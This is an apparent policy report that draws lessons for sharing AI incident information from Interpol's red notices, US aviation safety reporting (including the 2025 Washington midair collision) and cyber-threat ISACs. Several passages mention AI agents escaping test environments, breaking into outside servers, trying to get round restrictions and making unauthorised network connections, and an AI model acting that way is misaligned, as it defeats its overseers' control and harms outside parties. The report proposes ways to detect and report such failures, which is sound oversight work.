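### Messages that the centre cannot read

Since November 2024, Interpol's rules have barred the Secretariat from reading direct messages it did not receive, unless the bureau concerned gives permission or the Secretariat becomes aware of a possible breach. Members approved the change as part of a package, by 120 votes to 13 with five abstentions (INTERPOL, 2024). A year later, they placed similar limits on the independent commission that hears complaints about Interpol's files. Magri and Bromund point out that, at the time, Interpol was introducing a new messaging platform that makes messages easier to search.

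If Interpol refuses a red notice for a dissident because the case is political, the same government could send a message the next day asking another country to arrest the dissident on the same facts. This would break Interpol's rule against further cooperation through its channels on a matter it has rejected as political, but nobody at Interpol would know. According to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026), the BBC has reported that countries do trace people through messages instead of notices, which the target could challenge.

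There is also good reason to keep the centre out of private messages, because police forces will not discuss a live investigation over a network if they expect staff from other countries to read it. AI labs would probably be just as reluctant to share their logs. As a compromise, the centre could see only who wrote to whom, when, and whether the message requested an arrest. That would catch some attempts to get round a refusal, but only if senders labelled their messages honestly.

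Direct messages depend on the centre in another way, because the Secretariat manages the infrastructure that carries them. A long failure of that infrastructure would disrupt all three routes. Police could still cooperate through bilateral or regional channels outside Interpol, but a country with few such channels would lose much more than one with many.

### Two people whose governments pursued them

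Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from China, left the country in 2012 and settled in Turkey. In July 2021, while he was on his way to seek asylum in the Netherlands, Moroccan authorities detained him at Casablanca airport on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol's review before publication had failed to stop the notice. Interpol cancelled it in August, apparently after receiving new information, but Hasan still spent 43 months in jail, according to *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026). Under Interpol's rules, a country that acts on a notice is responsible for what it does.

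The other case involved a Russian diffusion seeking the arrest of Igor Pestrikov, who left Russia with his family after refusing in 2022 to sell metal products to buyers chosen by the government. JURIST reports that the diffusion remained active for two years, during which he could not rent an apartment. The damage came from people who were not police officers and had no part in Interpol's review. Information about a suspected fault in an AI product could likewise reach customers and insurers who never see the correction.

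Pestrikov's story came out in January 2026, when the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. Russia had 4,817 red notices and 5,240 diffusions seeking arrests in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. Many of these may well concern real criminals. Russia used both routes heavily, but the totals don't show which one it abused more. The refusal figures don't show this either, because they combine notices with diffusions.

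### What the defences catch and miss

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids the organisation from activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. Article 2 requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These articles give reviewers clear grounds to refuse a request to arrest someone for belonging to an opposition party. They are harder to apply when a government accuses a critic of an ordinary crime, because a reviewer in Lyon cannot easily tell whether the charge is false. Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) describes the case of Andrei Hnyot, a Belarusian filmmaker who spent a year in detention abroad on fabricated tax charges.

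In 2024 the task force refused or cancelled a record 2,462 notices and diffusions, up from 1,598 the year before, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. Interpol issued 15,548 red notices that year, also a record. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis breaks down the refusals and cancellations in *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*:

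| Reason | Refusals and cancellations, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Article 2 (human rights) | 111 |
| Article 3 (political and similar matters) | 194 |
| Other, such as unmet criteria or an uncooperative requesting country | 2,157 |

Only about one in eight therefore concerned politics or human rights. The true share may be higher, since a reviewer who distrusts a request might reject it on a simpler ground. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* puts the task force's staff at 45. At 2024's volume, that is about 345 published red notices per person, not counting refused requests, diffusions and the older notices they re-examine.

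Anyone who believes that Interpol holds improper data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, an independent body whose orders to delete a record bind Interpol. Complainants can supply evidence that the task force never had, so the commission catches cases that the first review missed. JURIST reports that it removed at least 322 notices in 2024. Admissible requests rose from 975 in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to JD Supra's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024*, and 30 per cent of the 2024 deletion requests took more than nine months. The European Criminal Bar Association's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) lists delays first among the problems Interpol should fix.

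The commission can help only people who know or suspect that they need its help. Interpol publishes fewer than a tenth of about 86,000 active red notices, and some people discover theirs when an officer stops them at a border. They cannot sue Interpol instead, because it has immunity from legal proceedings. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026) notes that the campaign group Freedom House documented only 11 politically motivated uses of red notices or diffusions in 2025, a count that leaves out everyone whose case never became public.

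After a deletion, Interpol notifies its members and asks them to update their national databases, which it cannot change itself. The country that wanted the person can keep them on its domestic wanted list and approach other governments outside Interpol.

Interpol also issues silver notices, which help police trace criminals' assets. Its General Assembly in Hong Kong made this type of alert permanent in late 2026. Ben Keith, a lawyer who handles Interpol cases, told Tatlow that the silver notice would help to fight crime but has fewer checks than a red notice and is "easier to get and harder to remove". Banks may freeze a person's accounts as soon as a search for assets begins, and Keith fears that some people will be bankrupt before they can get the notice removed.

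### Secret measures and Interpol's reply

If a bureau keeps submitting improper requests, the Secretariat can review everything it sends more closely or suspend some of its rights. Interpol's Executive Committee must approve any suspension longer than three months. Interpol rarely discloses which countries are subject to these measures, but in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it announced that it would route Russian diffusions through its own staff for checks. This made Russia's peer-to-peer route more like a hub, while other countries could still send diffusions directly. According to JURIST, the BBC found that Interpol quietly dropped some of its measures against Russia in 2025. Disclose reported from leaked internal documents that six countries, including Russia, Belarus and Syria, were under such measures in April 2025.

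Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026) argue in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* that Interpol should name every country under restriction. They cite an Interpol official's account of one country's bureau that broke the rules in 30 to 40 per cent of its notices over six months, many of them aimed at activists and critics. Monitoring reportedly reduced the rate to zero within two years, but the official did not name the country. A UK parliamentary committee has gone further, accusing the Secretariat of refusing to acknowledge a problem.

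Interpol replies that it reviews every red notice carefully, that notices regularly lead to the arrest of murderers and other serious criminals, and that most requests are sound. In a response published by Euronews (2023), it said it had refused 483 of 23,716 alerts for wanted persons in 2021, or about 2 per cent. This low rate is reassuring only if reviewers catch most improper requests, and nobody can measure how many they miss. A spokesperson told Tatlow that Interpol's data rules prevent it from publishing figures for individual countries, and that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids "potential politicization".

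Many of the critics are lawyers who represent people trying to remove notices, so they see the worst cases. Their proposal still seems sound. Interpol could publish how many of each country's requests it refuses without revealing anything about an investigation, and members would know whose requests to treat with caution. But the members would have to agree to this, and those refused most often would have little reason to do so. An AI hub could avoid this problem by deciding, before anyone joins, which statistics it will publish about each member.

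### Money and office

A country that pays for a shared body or holds its senior posts can gain influence over it without breaking its data rules. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates gave Interpol $54 million, about as much as all other members combined, according to the Wikipedia article reproduced by Surf Wiki. Large voluntary gifts are risky even if the donor asks for nothing, because staff may hesitate to restrict a country that funds their projects.

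Two presidents have raised similar concerns because each held a senior post in a government whose requests Interpol was supposed to judge impartially. The president does not run the organisation day to day but chairs the Executive Committee, which must approve any long suspension of a bureau by the Secretariat. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, became president in 2016 and disappeared on a trip to China in 2018; a Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. Ahmed Naser Al-Raisi, a senior official in the Emirati interior ministry, won the post in 2021 despite torture complaints against him, which the Emirates rejected. Neither case shows that a president interfered with a particular notice.

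There is more specific evidence of an attempt to buy individual decisions. French authorities are prosecuting Vitalie Pirlog, a former chair of Interpol's complaints commission (CCF), over an alleged scheme that removed red notices. According to Disclose's *Moldovan affair*, the scheme also relied on officers in Interpol's bureau in Moldova. The charges include bribery, and Pirlog is presumed innocent. The commission wrote in its *Annual Activity Report 2023* that it had spent resources countering a corrupt international scheme to get notices deleted. An AI hub that could withdraw product warnings would face a similar risk of corruption, so it should require more than one person to approve each withdrawal and keep a record that members can inspect.

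### Where the comparison with AI stops

The police forces that Interpol links do not compete for customers, so Peru loses nothing if Spain catches a fugitive using fingerprints that Peru supplied. Because AI labs compete, they would probably restrict access to their records far more often than police bureaus do. A hub that copied Interpol's access rules exactly could end up with a large database that few members could read.

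The incentives to report also differ. A government that requests a red notice is reporting somebody else's alleged wrongdoing and hopes to benefit from the notice, whereas an AI incident report usually describes the sender's own failure. Interpol therefore has to keep out improper requests, while an AI hub would have more trouble getting labs to report at all. Interpol's experience is more relevant to reports that one company or country makes about another's model, because the sender could use them to harm a competitor.

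Most Interpol messages are also requests for action, such as finding a person or identifying a body. Once police have fulfilled the request, the sender must withdraw the notice. But information about an AI failure remains useful after the developer has fixed the fault, and becomes more useful when people can compare that failure with others.

Two of Interpol's tools come closer to this. Purple notices warn members about criminals' methods, devices and hiding places, much as an AI hub might warn labs about a way that agents escape from test environments. In crime analysis files, the Secretariat's staff combine data from several countries to look for patterns. Access to these files is restricted, and a country can join a project only if all existing participants agree. When the project ends, Interpol must destroy the file, though it may keep its analysts' report.

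## Aviation: confidential reports and pooled flight data

Pilots who file safety reports are often describing their own mistakes, as an AI developer does when it reports that its agent broke into someone else's server. The United States has two large hubs for aviation safety information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects written accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools airlines' flight recordings and staff reports with government radar data. Both had been running for years when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided beside an airport near Washington in January 2025. Airplanes and helicopters had often come close to each other there before the collision.

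### A warning that reached only one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, United quickly warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says there was no system for getting such details to other companies' pilots.

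The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. It soon decided that it was the wrong body to receive the reports, because it could also fine pilots or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as saying that its enforcement role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program". In August the FAA agreed to hand the programme to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, and NASA took over on 15 April 1976. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it already employed researchers who studied human error.

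The system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins in its first three months under NASA, according to an early account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* gives an industry advisory committee much of the credit for the programme's acceptance. Its members helped design the system and then argued for it in their own unions.

### What happens to a report

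In April 2024, an airline pilot told ASRS about an approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The plane's collision-avoidance system had sounded an alert because a helicopter was about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested timing approaches to keep airliners and helicopters further apart. The account appears in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the 2025 collision.

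Reports like this one arrive online, by post or through an airline's own reporting system. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts then screen each report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell a routine slip from a hazard. If a report describes an urgent danger, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. They also group reports about the same event into a single record and choose which ones need a full analysis. During that analysis, they may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.

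NASA can call a reporter with questions only until it finishes removing the reporter's identity. Each form has an identity strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report, and after that nobody can get the reporter's name from NASA's files. Staff also remove company names, according to slides by NASA (2021). The edited record then goes into a database that anyone in the world can search.

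Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. NASA says intake now generally exceeds 10,000 reports a month. The total since 1976 is more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In the first three months, the ratio was one to 11. It may have fallen because the system now receives many more routine reports, since pilots have good reason to file one after even a small mistake.

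An ASRS alert can prompt a quick fix. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge a warning painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway. Another led the FAA to correct a navigation chart. But ASRS cannot require changes, so an airport or FAA office that disagrees with an alert need not act on it.

### Why pilots report before anyone asks

US regulations forbid the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, to penalise a pilot, except in cases of crime or accident. This does not help a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in some other way, such as on radar. The FAA therefore offers a waiver as well. It may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the case meets the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

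- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude, and the FAA opens a case three weeks later. A pilot who reported the mistake to NASA on the third day can prove it with the returned identity strip and keep flying, but one who waited to see whether anyone had noticed has missed the 10-day deadline. It therefore makes sense for pilots to report every slip promptly, including the many that the FAA would never have discovered.

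A pilot can file as many reports as necessary without losing the protection. After a finding of violation, even one for which the FAA waives the penalty, the pilot has to go five years without another finding to qualify again.

The waiver is the FAA's promise about its own penalties, so it does not bind a court hearing a claim for damages. Unlike the ban on using reports, it appears in FAA guidance and lacks the force of law. NASA is also not fully independent, because the FAA helps fund the system and only the FAA can grant the waiver. Still, the FAA says confidentiality has not been breached under NASA's management, and pilots' continued use of the system suggests that they believe it.

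### Sharing between countries

ASRS serves the United States, but other countries have copied it. Britain set up a similar system in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. The operators of these systems have met in an international group since 1989, but each system has its own reports and rules.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets common rules for accidents and serious incidents in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. The country where an accident happens normally investigates it, to prevent another one rather than to assign blame. It notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, as well as the airline's home country, and each can send a representative to take part. The investigating country also reports to ICAO's central database, ADREP. Aviation thus uses peer-to-peer exchange for the countries that may need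 to act at once, and a hub for comparing accidents over many years. The later Annex 19 covers countries' own voluntary reporting systems.

EU countries also share reports of less serious events. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which generally has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Each country keeps its own database and copies the records to the European Central Repository, where authorities in the other member countries can search them. Airlines and manufacturers have to request records. This is a network of national hubs with a shared store, so if the store failed, each country would still have its own records.

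The regulation bars the databases from holding individuals' names and addresses. It also forbids employers from punishing staff over what they report, and governments from prosecuting unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report. These protections exclude wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The EU therefore combines a legal duty to report with protection for people who report. GovAI's proposal for compulsory near-miss reports on AI could include similar protections, which would partly answer the objection that a duty to report makes people say less.

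An AI version of Annex 13 would have to require the developer or its government to notify the affected country. In aviation, the country where a crash happens knows first and notifies the country where the aircraft was designed. In the Medicare case, the US developer knew first, and Australia, where the harm occurred, was unaware of it.

### ASIAS: a pool that members can question

Written reports depend on somebody noticing a problem, but aircraft recorders store data on every flight, and airlines analyse this data for signs of danger. Many airlines also invite staff to report mistakes internally. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials decides whether to accept each report, and nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the person who sent it.

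ASIAS brings the two kinds of airline data together. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, runs the programme. MITRE removes identifying details from the data, combines it and gives members charts of the results. It also analyses radar, airport and weather data. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. It can draw on recordings from more than 32 million flights.

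By the NTSB's description, ASIAS is a hub, because the airlines transmit their data and MITRE pools it. A system like this could instead run on federated queries, with each airline keeping its own recordings. The table compares the two designs.

| | ASIAS | Federated query |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the airline | Staff reports and flight recordings | A count or other summary |
| Who removes identifying details | MITRE, after receiving the data | The airline, before it answers |
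| Who can ask a question | Participants, and certain outsiders under special agreements | Members, under rules they agree in advance |
| What the questioner receives | Combined results | Combined results |

An airline asking a question would notice little difference between the two designs, because it never sees another airline's records. The designs differ in what the airline must entrust to the operator. An airline in ASIAS relies on MITRE to protect detailed data that has already left the company. In return, analysts can look for patterns that nobody had in mind when the airlines supplied the data, without asking 45 companies to run a new search.

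The pool is slow. PSA Airlines, whose jet was in the Washington collision, reviewed ASIAS results every month to compare itself with other carriers, but it said its data took three to six months to appear. That delay may be acceptable for an aircraft type that flies for decades, but an AI developer can replace a model before data about it would appear.

Outsiders also have limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request ASIAS information only in connection with specific accidents involving US airlines. The programme's Executive Board must approve each request and review the material before the NTSB publishes it. These rules reassure the airlines, but they also prevent the country's accident investigators from using ASIAS to look for dangerous patterns before an accident happens.

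### What the records showed before the collision

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In the following weeks, ASIAS gave investigators a count of earlier close encounters at the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

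The larger number works out to about 16 close approaches per 1,000 commercial operations, since the airport handled 944,179 of them in the same period (Michigan Public, 2025). Many of these approaches probably broke no rule, because pilots who could see the other aircraft were allowed to keep clear of it by eye. That explanation is less convincing for the 85 closest encounters.

Several other systems held evidence of the same danger, but they differed greatly in how much they contained and who could see it.

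| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |
| ASRS | 33 close calls between airplanes and helicopters, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Airline pilots' reports to their employers | About 18 such close calls a year, 2020 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Cockpit commands to avoid a helicopter | 1.6 a month, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
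| Radar: airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month, 2018 to 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Radar: within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 390 a month, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |

The rows count different things, so they cannot be added or compared directly, but they show how little of the traffic problem reached the voluntary reporting systems. Pilots cannot report a helicopter they never noticed, and a pilot who has one in sight may not think it worth reporting. The Army's empty file was the most misleading, because anyone who relied on it would have concluded that Army helicopters had no trouble there.

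The airlines' flight recordings had a gap at low altitude. Cockpit collision-avoidance systems first warn of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, command the pilots to climb or descend. To avoid false alarms, they stop issuing these commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The traffic warnings continue below that height, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them in the data that airlines analyse. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further out, but could not detect the same kind of event closer to the runway.

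A national comparison would have been falsely reassuring. The airport had 13.9 avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. An analyst using this rate to choose which airports to investigate would probably have chosen others.

Better measures existed, but there was no agreed definition of a dangerously close approach. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, that successive estimates of the number of such approaches conflicted. ASIAS already had access to the radar data that produced the count of 15,214 but did not actively monitor them. The data came from the FAA itself, so airlines' trade secrets were no obstacle.

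### Was the network at fault?

Skores reports in *What experts have to say about one of the country's busiest airports* that the acting head of the FAA told senators "Something was missed". The agency's data analysts had missed the danger, but its controllers in the airport's tower had not. They had formed a working group after a near collision in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet. The group proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route next to the airport and asked the FAA to mark danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA did not move the route, and it rejected the markings because "hotspots" on its charts referred to dangers on the ground.

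Anyone could even have found the danger without incident reports, by drawing the helicopter and airplane paths together. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal descent to the runway involved.

The FAA's automated radar system also flagged 874 encounters around the airport for human review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none as a near collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so a dangerous practice that the rules allowed could pass review every time.

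The FAA had a duty to act, because its orders required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had documented such reviews for Washington. Airlines have a legal duty to warn others about hazards they identify, but PSA had no access to the radar measurements that would have revealed this one. The FAA had those measurements, but Price points out that the guidance for its own air traffic service did not call for sharing hazards with outside organisations. The FAA had the most data and the power to change the route, but nobody made sure that it carried out its reviews.

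The network did fail in one important respect: investigators found that helicopter operators were largely unaware of the collision-avoidance alerts they had caused in airliners. A helicopter crew may never learn of an alert if their own aircraft has no collision-avoidance system. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The Army took no part in ASIAS and seldom asked the FAA for data, so it lacked most of the evidence about its own flights.

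A direct message from the FAA to the Army might well have helped. Radar data showed that 49 per cent of helicopters on the route beside the airport had exceeded the route's altitude limit at least once, and the Black Hawk was above the limit when it collided with the jet. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety purposes. If the FAA had sent the Army a list of the flights that exceeded the limit, the unit's commanders would have had a specific problem to correct, whether or not the route changed.

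The NTSB gave more weight to the failure to act than to the lack of data sharing. Its summary, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the location of the route and the FAA's failure to review data and act on recommendations in the probable cause, and lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. This ranking seems right. Wider sharing would have given more people a chance to object, but the FAA had already heard the objection from its own controllers.

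The NTSB's recommendations address both problems. It wants the FAA to define "close encounter", publish a database of these encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or a collision-avoidance command. It also wants an outside audit of how the air traffic service shares data. A public database would let journalists and local officials ask questions that the agency had not considered. But the FAA might stop updating it, as it did with its public list of near collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

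The NTSB cannot order the FAA to adopt its recommendations. On 11 March 2025 it urgently recommended closing the stretch of the route beside the airport whenever the runway involved was in use. The FAA removed that stretch from the charts three days later, about a decade after the controllers first raised the issue.

### Why a small industry is harder to protect

Aviation is an attractive example for AI to follow, and Singapore has cited it to support its AI reporting pilot. The strongest similarity is shared equipment. Dozens of airlines fly the same type of aircraft, and thousands of companies use the same AI model, so all the others can learn from one user's near miss.

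ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous because there are so many pilots. A report about a confusing approach in a common type of jet could have come from any of thousands of people, even if it gives the airport and the month. There are so few leading AI developers that deleting a company's name from a report, as NASA does, would do little to hide which company it was.

The details that identify a developer are often the ones that make its report useful. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, its tools and permissions, and its messages to other agents. The experts also warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. An AI hub could address these risks by restricting the full record to a few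 cleared analysts and publishing only the type of failure and the remedy, but it would then lack the rich public database that makes ASRS valuable to researchers.

A hub could more easily hide the identities of companies that use AI models than of companies that make them. If hundreds of banks and hospitals reported problems with the same model, the hub could conceal which one had sent a particular report. Several matching reports would also provide evidence about the model independent of its developer. This is closer to aviation, where the airlines that report trouble with an aircraft are usually not its manufacturer. Users' reports would not reveal what happens inside a developer's own tests, where the 2026 control incidents began.

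ASRS protects individuals, such as pilots, who report, while its AI equivalent would more often receive reports from a company's lawyers. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA maintains for different groups of aviation workers. An AI hub could similarly accept reports directly from engineers and testers, return the strip that identifies the reporter and destroy the original report. However, an employer could probably guess which member of a small team had written about a particular test, so the law would also have to forbid retaliation.

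### Lending the waiver to AI developers

The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots because the FAA could otherwise stop them from flying. A regulator that has no penalties, or never uses them, has nothing comparable to offer. The EU's AI Office can enforce rules against developers, so it could offer a similar waiver. US federal agencies would have much less to waive because they have no clear statute on reporting agent breakouts.

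Some of the conditions would also work poorly for a company. An airline pilot can reasonably hope to go five years without a violation, but a developer that runs thousands of agents might lose its protection after the first finding and then have little reason to report the next failure. A better rule might withdraw the waiver only if the same fault recurred after the developer had promised to fix it.

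The 10-day limit would be easier to adopt. OpenAI would have missed it by 19 days in the Medicare case. The deadline would have given a developer a reason to send a short preliminary notice while it was still investigating. But the developer could not have counted on the waiver, because the FAA's version excludes accidents and an AI regulator might similarly exclude breaches that affected outsiders. The waiver would then apply mainly to near misses, where it would probably produce the most new information.

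Destroying the original report would be a mistake in serious AI incidents. ASRS can safely destroy its originals because separate investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. After an AI agent escapes containment, the logs may be the only evidence, so the developer should have to preserve them even if the hub deletes its own copy.

### Measurements and a named recipient

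ASIAS can combine data from 45 airlines because altitude, speed and position mean the same thing on every aircraft. AI developers have no common measure for an agent's attempts to get round a restriction. Even in aviation, the Washington data were hard to use because there was no agreed definition of "too close". AI developers and governments would need to define a few types of near miss precisely before pooling any data, starting with events that software can count automatically, such as an agent's unauthorised connection to an outside network.

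They would also have to check for gaps like the one below 900 feet. If a monitoring tool ignores certain agents or stops recording in certain tests, a low count could mean good behaviour or poor coverage. A hub should therefore collect both the number of runs each developer monitored and the number of events it found.

Somebody then has to respond to each report. In Washington, members of the controllers' working group recalled little feedback from senior managers on why the route had not been moved. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a reporting system for harm from AI and suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it uncovers without new AI-specific powers. That would work only if each alert went to a particular regulator. During the first three months of ASRS, the FAA and other recipients answered 108 of the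 130 alerts. An AI hub could set a deadline for each answer and publish the number of alerts still unanswered, including those sent to the government that funds it.

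## ISACs: sector hubs for cyber threats, and the plan for one on AI

Banks, hospitals and water companies in the United States warn each other about hackers through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), each a hub for the firms in one sector. Members usually report what an outsider did to them, whereas pilots who write to ASRS often report their own mistakes. In July 2025 the White House called for an ISAC devoted to AI. The government does not seem to have opened it yet, and other plans for sharing AI threat data have appeared since.

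The Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) dates from 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industry to set up such centers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms from dozens of countries fund it through membership fees. A bank in Singapore can use it to warn one in New York without either government handling the message.

### What happens to a bank's report

A typical report begins when a bank's security team finds that a fake invoice has installed malware on an employee's computer. The team sends the ISAC the file's digital fingerprint, the address of the server the malware contacted, and a note on how the attack worked. Analysts at the ISAC remove anything that identifies the bank or its customers and check whether other members have seen the same server.

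The analysts then judge how urgent the threat is. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, an article by the information technology sector's center (IT-ISAC), describes this as one of an ISAC's key roles, because members face many threats and need to know which to deal with first. Finally, the analysts label the warning to limit who may see it, and send it out. Other banks can block the server's address and search their own records for earlier contact with it.

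Leaving out the bank's name removes almost nothing the other members need, because the fingerprint and the server address describe the attacker. A report on a runaway AI agent is harder to anonymize, because the useful details concern the developer's own system.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a standard published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association.

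| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

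The association added the stricter amber label in August 2022, when it also renamed TLP:WHITE as TLP:CLEAR, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023).

By choosing between the two amber labels, a lab would decide whether a foreign institute may act as a hub for its warning. When a national body receives a TLP:AMBER warning, its "clients" include the organisations it serves. If a Japanese lab sent such a warning to the UK AI Security Institute, the institute could probably pass it to British labs that needed it. With TLP:AMBER+STRICT, the warning would have to stay inside the institute.

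The protocol is a simple form of originator control, so it depends on recipients keeping their promises. It also covers only who may see a report. A competitor that properly receives a TLP:GREEN report can use it to improve its own product, and no label prevents a regulator from opening an investigation. Companies that want protection against either need a contract or a law.

### A feed that depended on one supplier

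CISA also runs a free, voluntary feed called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes warnings between computers in real time. Congress required such a system in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and CISA created AIS the following year. Participants include federal agencies, private firms, ISACs, and foreign governments and companies. They mostly exchange indicators, technical signs of an attack such as the server address in the bank's report.

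CISA cannot name a firm that joins to other federal agencies without the firm's consent. But few firms have joined, and many have left. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) | Participants |
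|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

The volume fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. About four-fifths of that fall came in 2022, when one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items left. The inspector general's previous audit, in 2024, did not name the agency. It attributed the decision to unspecified security concerns about moving data from the agency's own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. In 2021, AIS lost half of its participants, but the volume fell by only 18 per cent.

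The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March of that year and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, supplying 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies and 89 per cent of the public one. The platform is a kind of hub, because it passes on data from its own customers. The indicators may come from many companies, but AIS would lose them all if the platform left.

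The auditors mainly blamed CISA for failing to recruit. The agency stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation found out about the feed only through its own research. An AI hub could not fix the same problem by recruiting, because there are only a few leading developers. It could instead ask members to give several months' notice before they stop sending data. It could also collect reports from companies that use AI models, so it would still learn of a developer's failures after that developer left.

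The number of indicators shared is a poor measure of their usefulness, because a feed can carry millions of stale or trivial ones and a single warning from an ISAC analyst might prevent a serious theft. The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of AIS, and ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed found the feed useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to reply.

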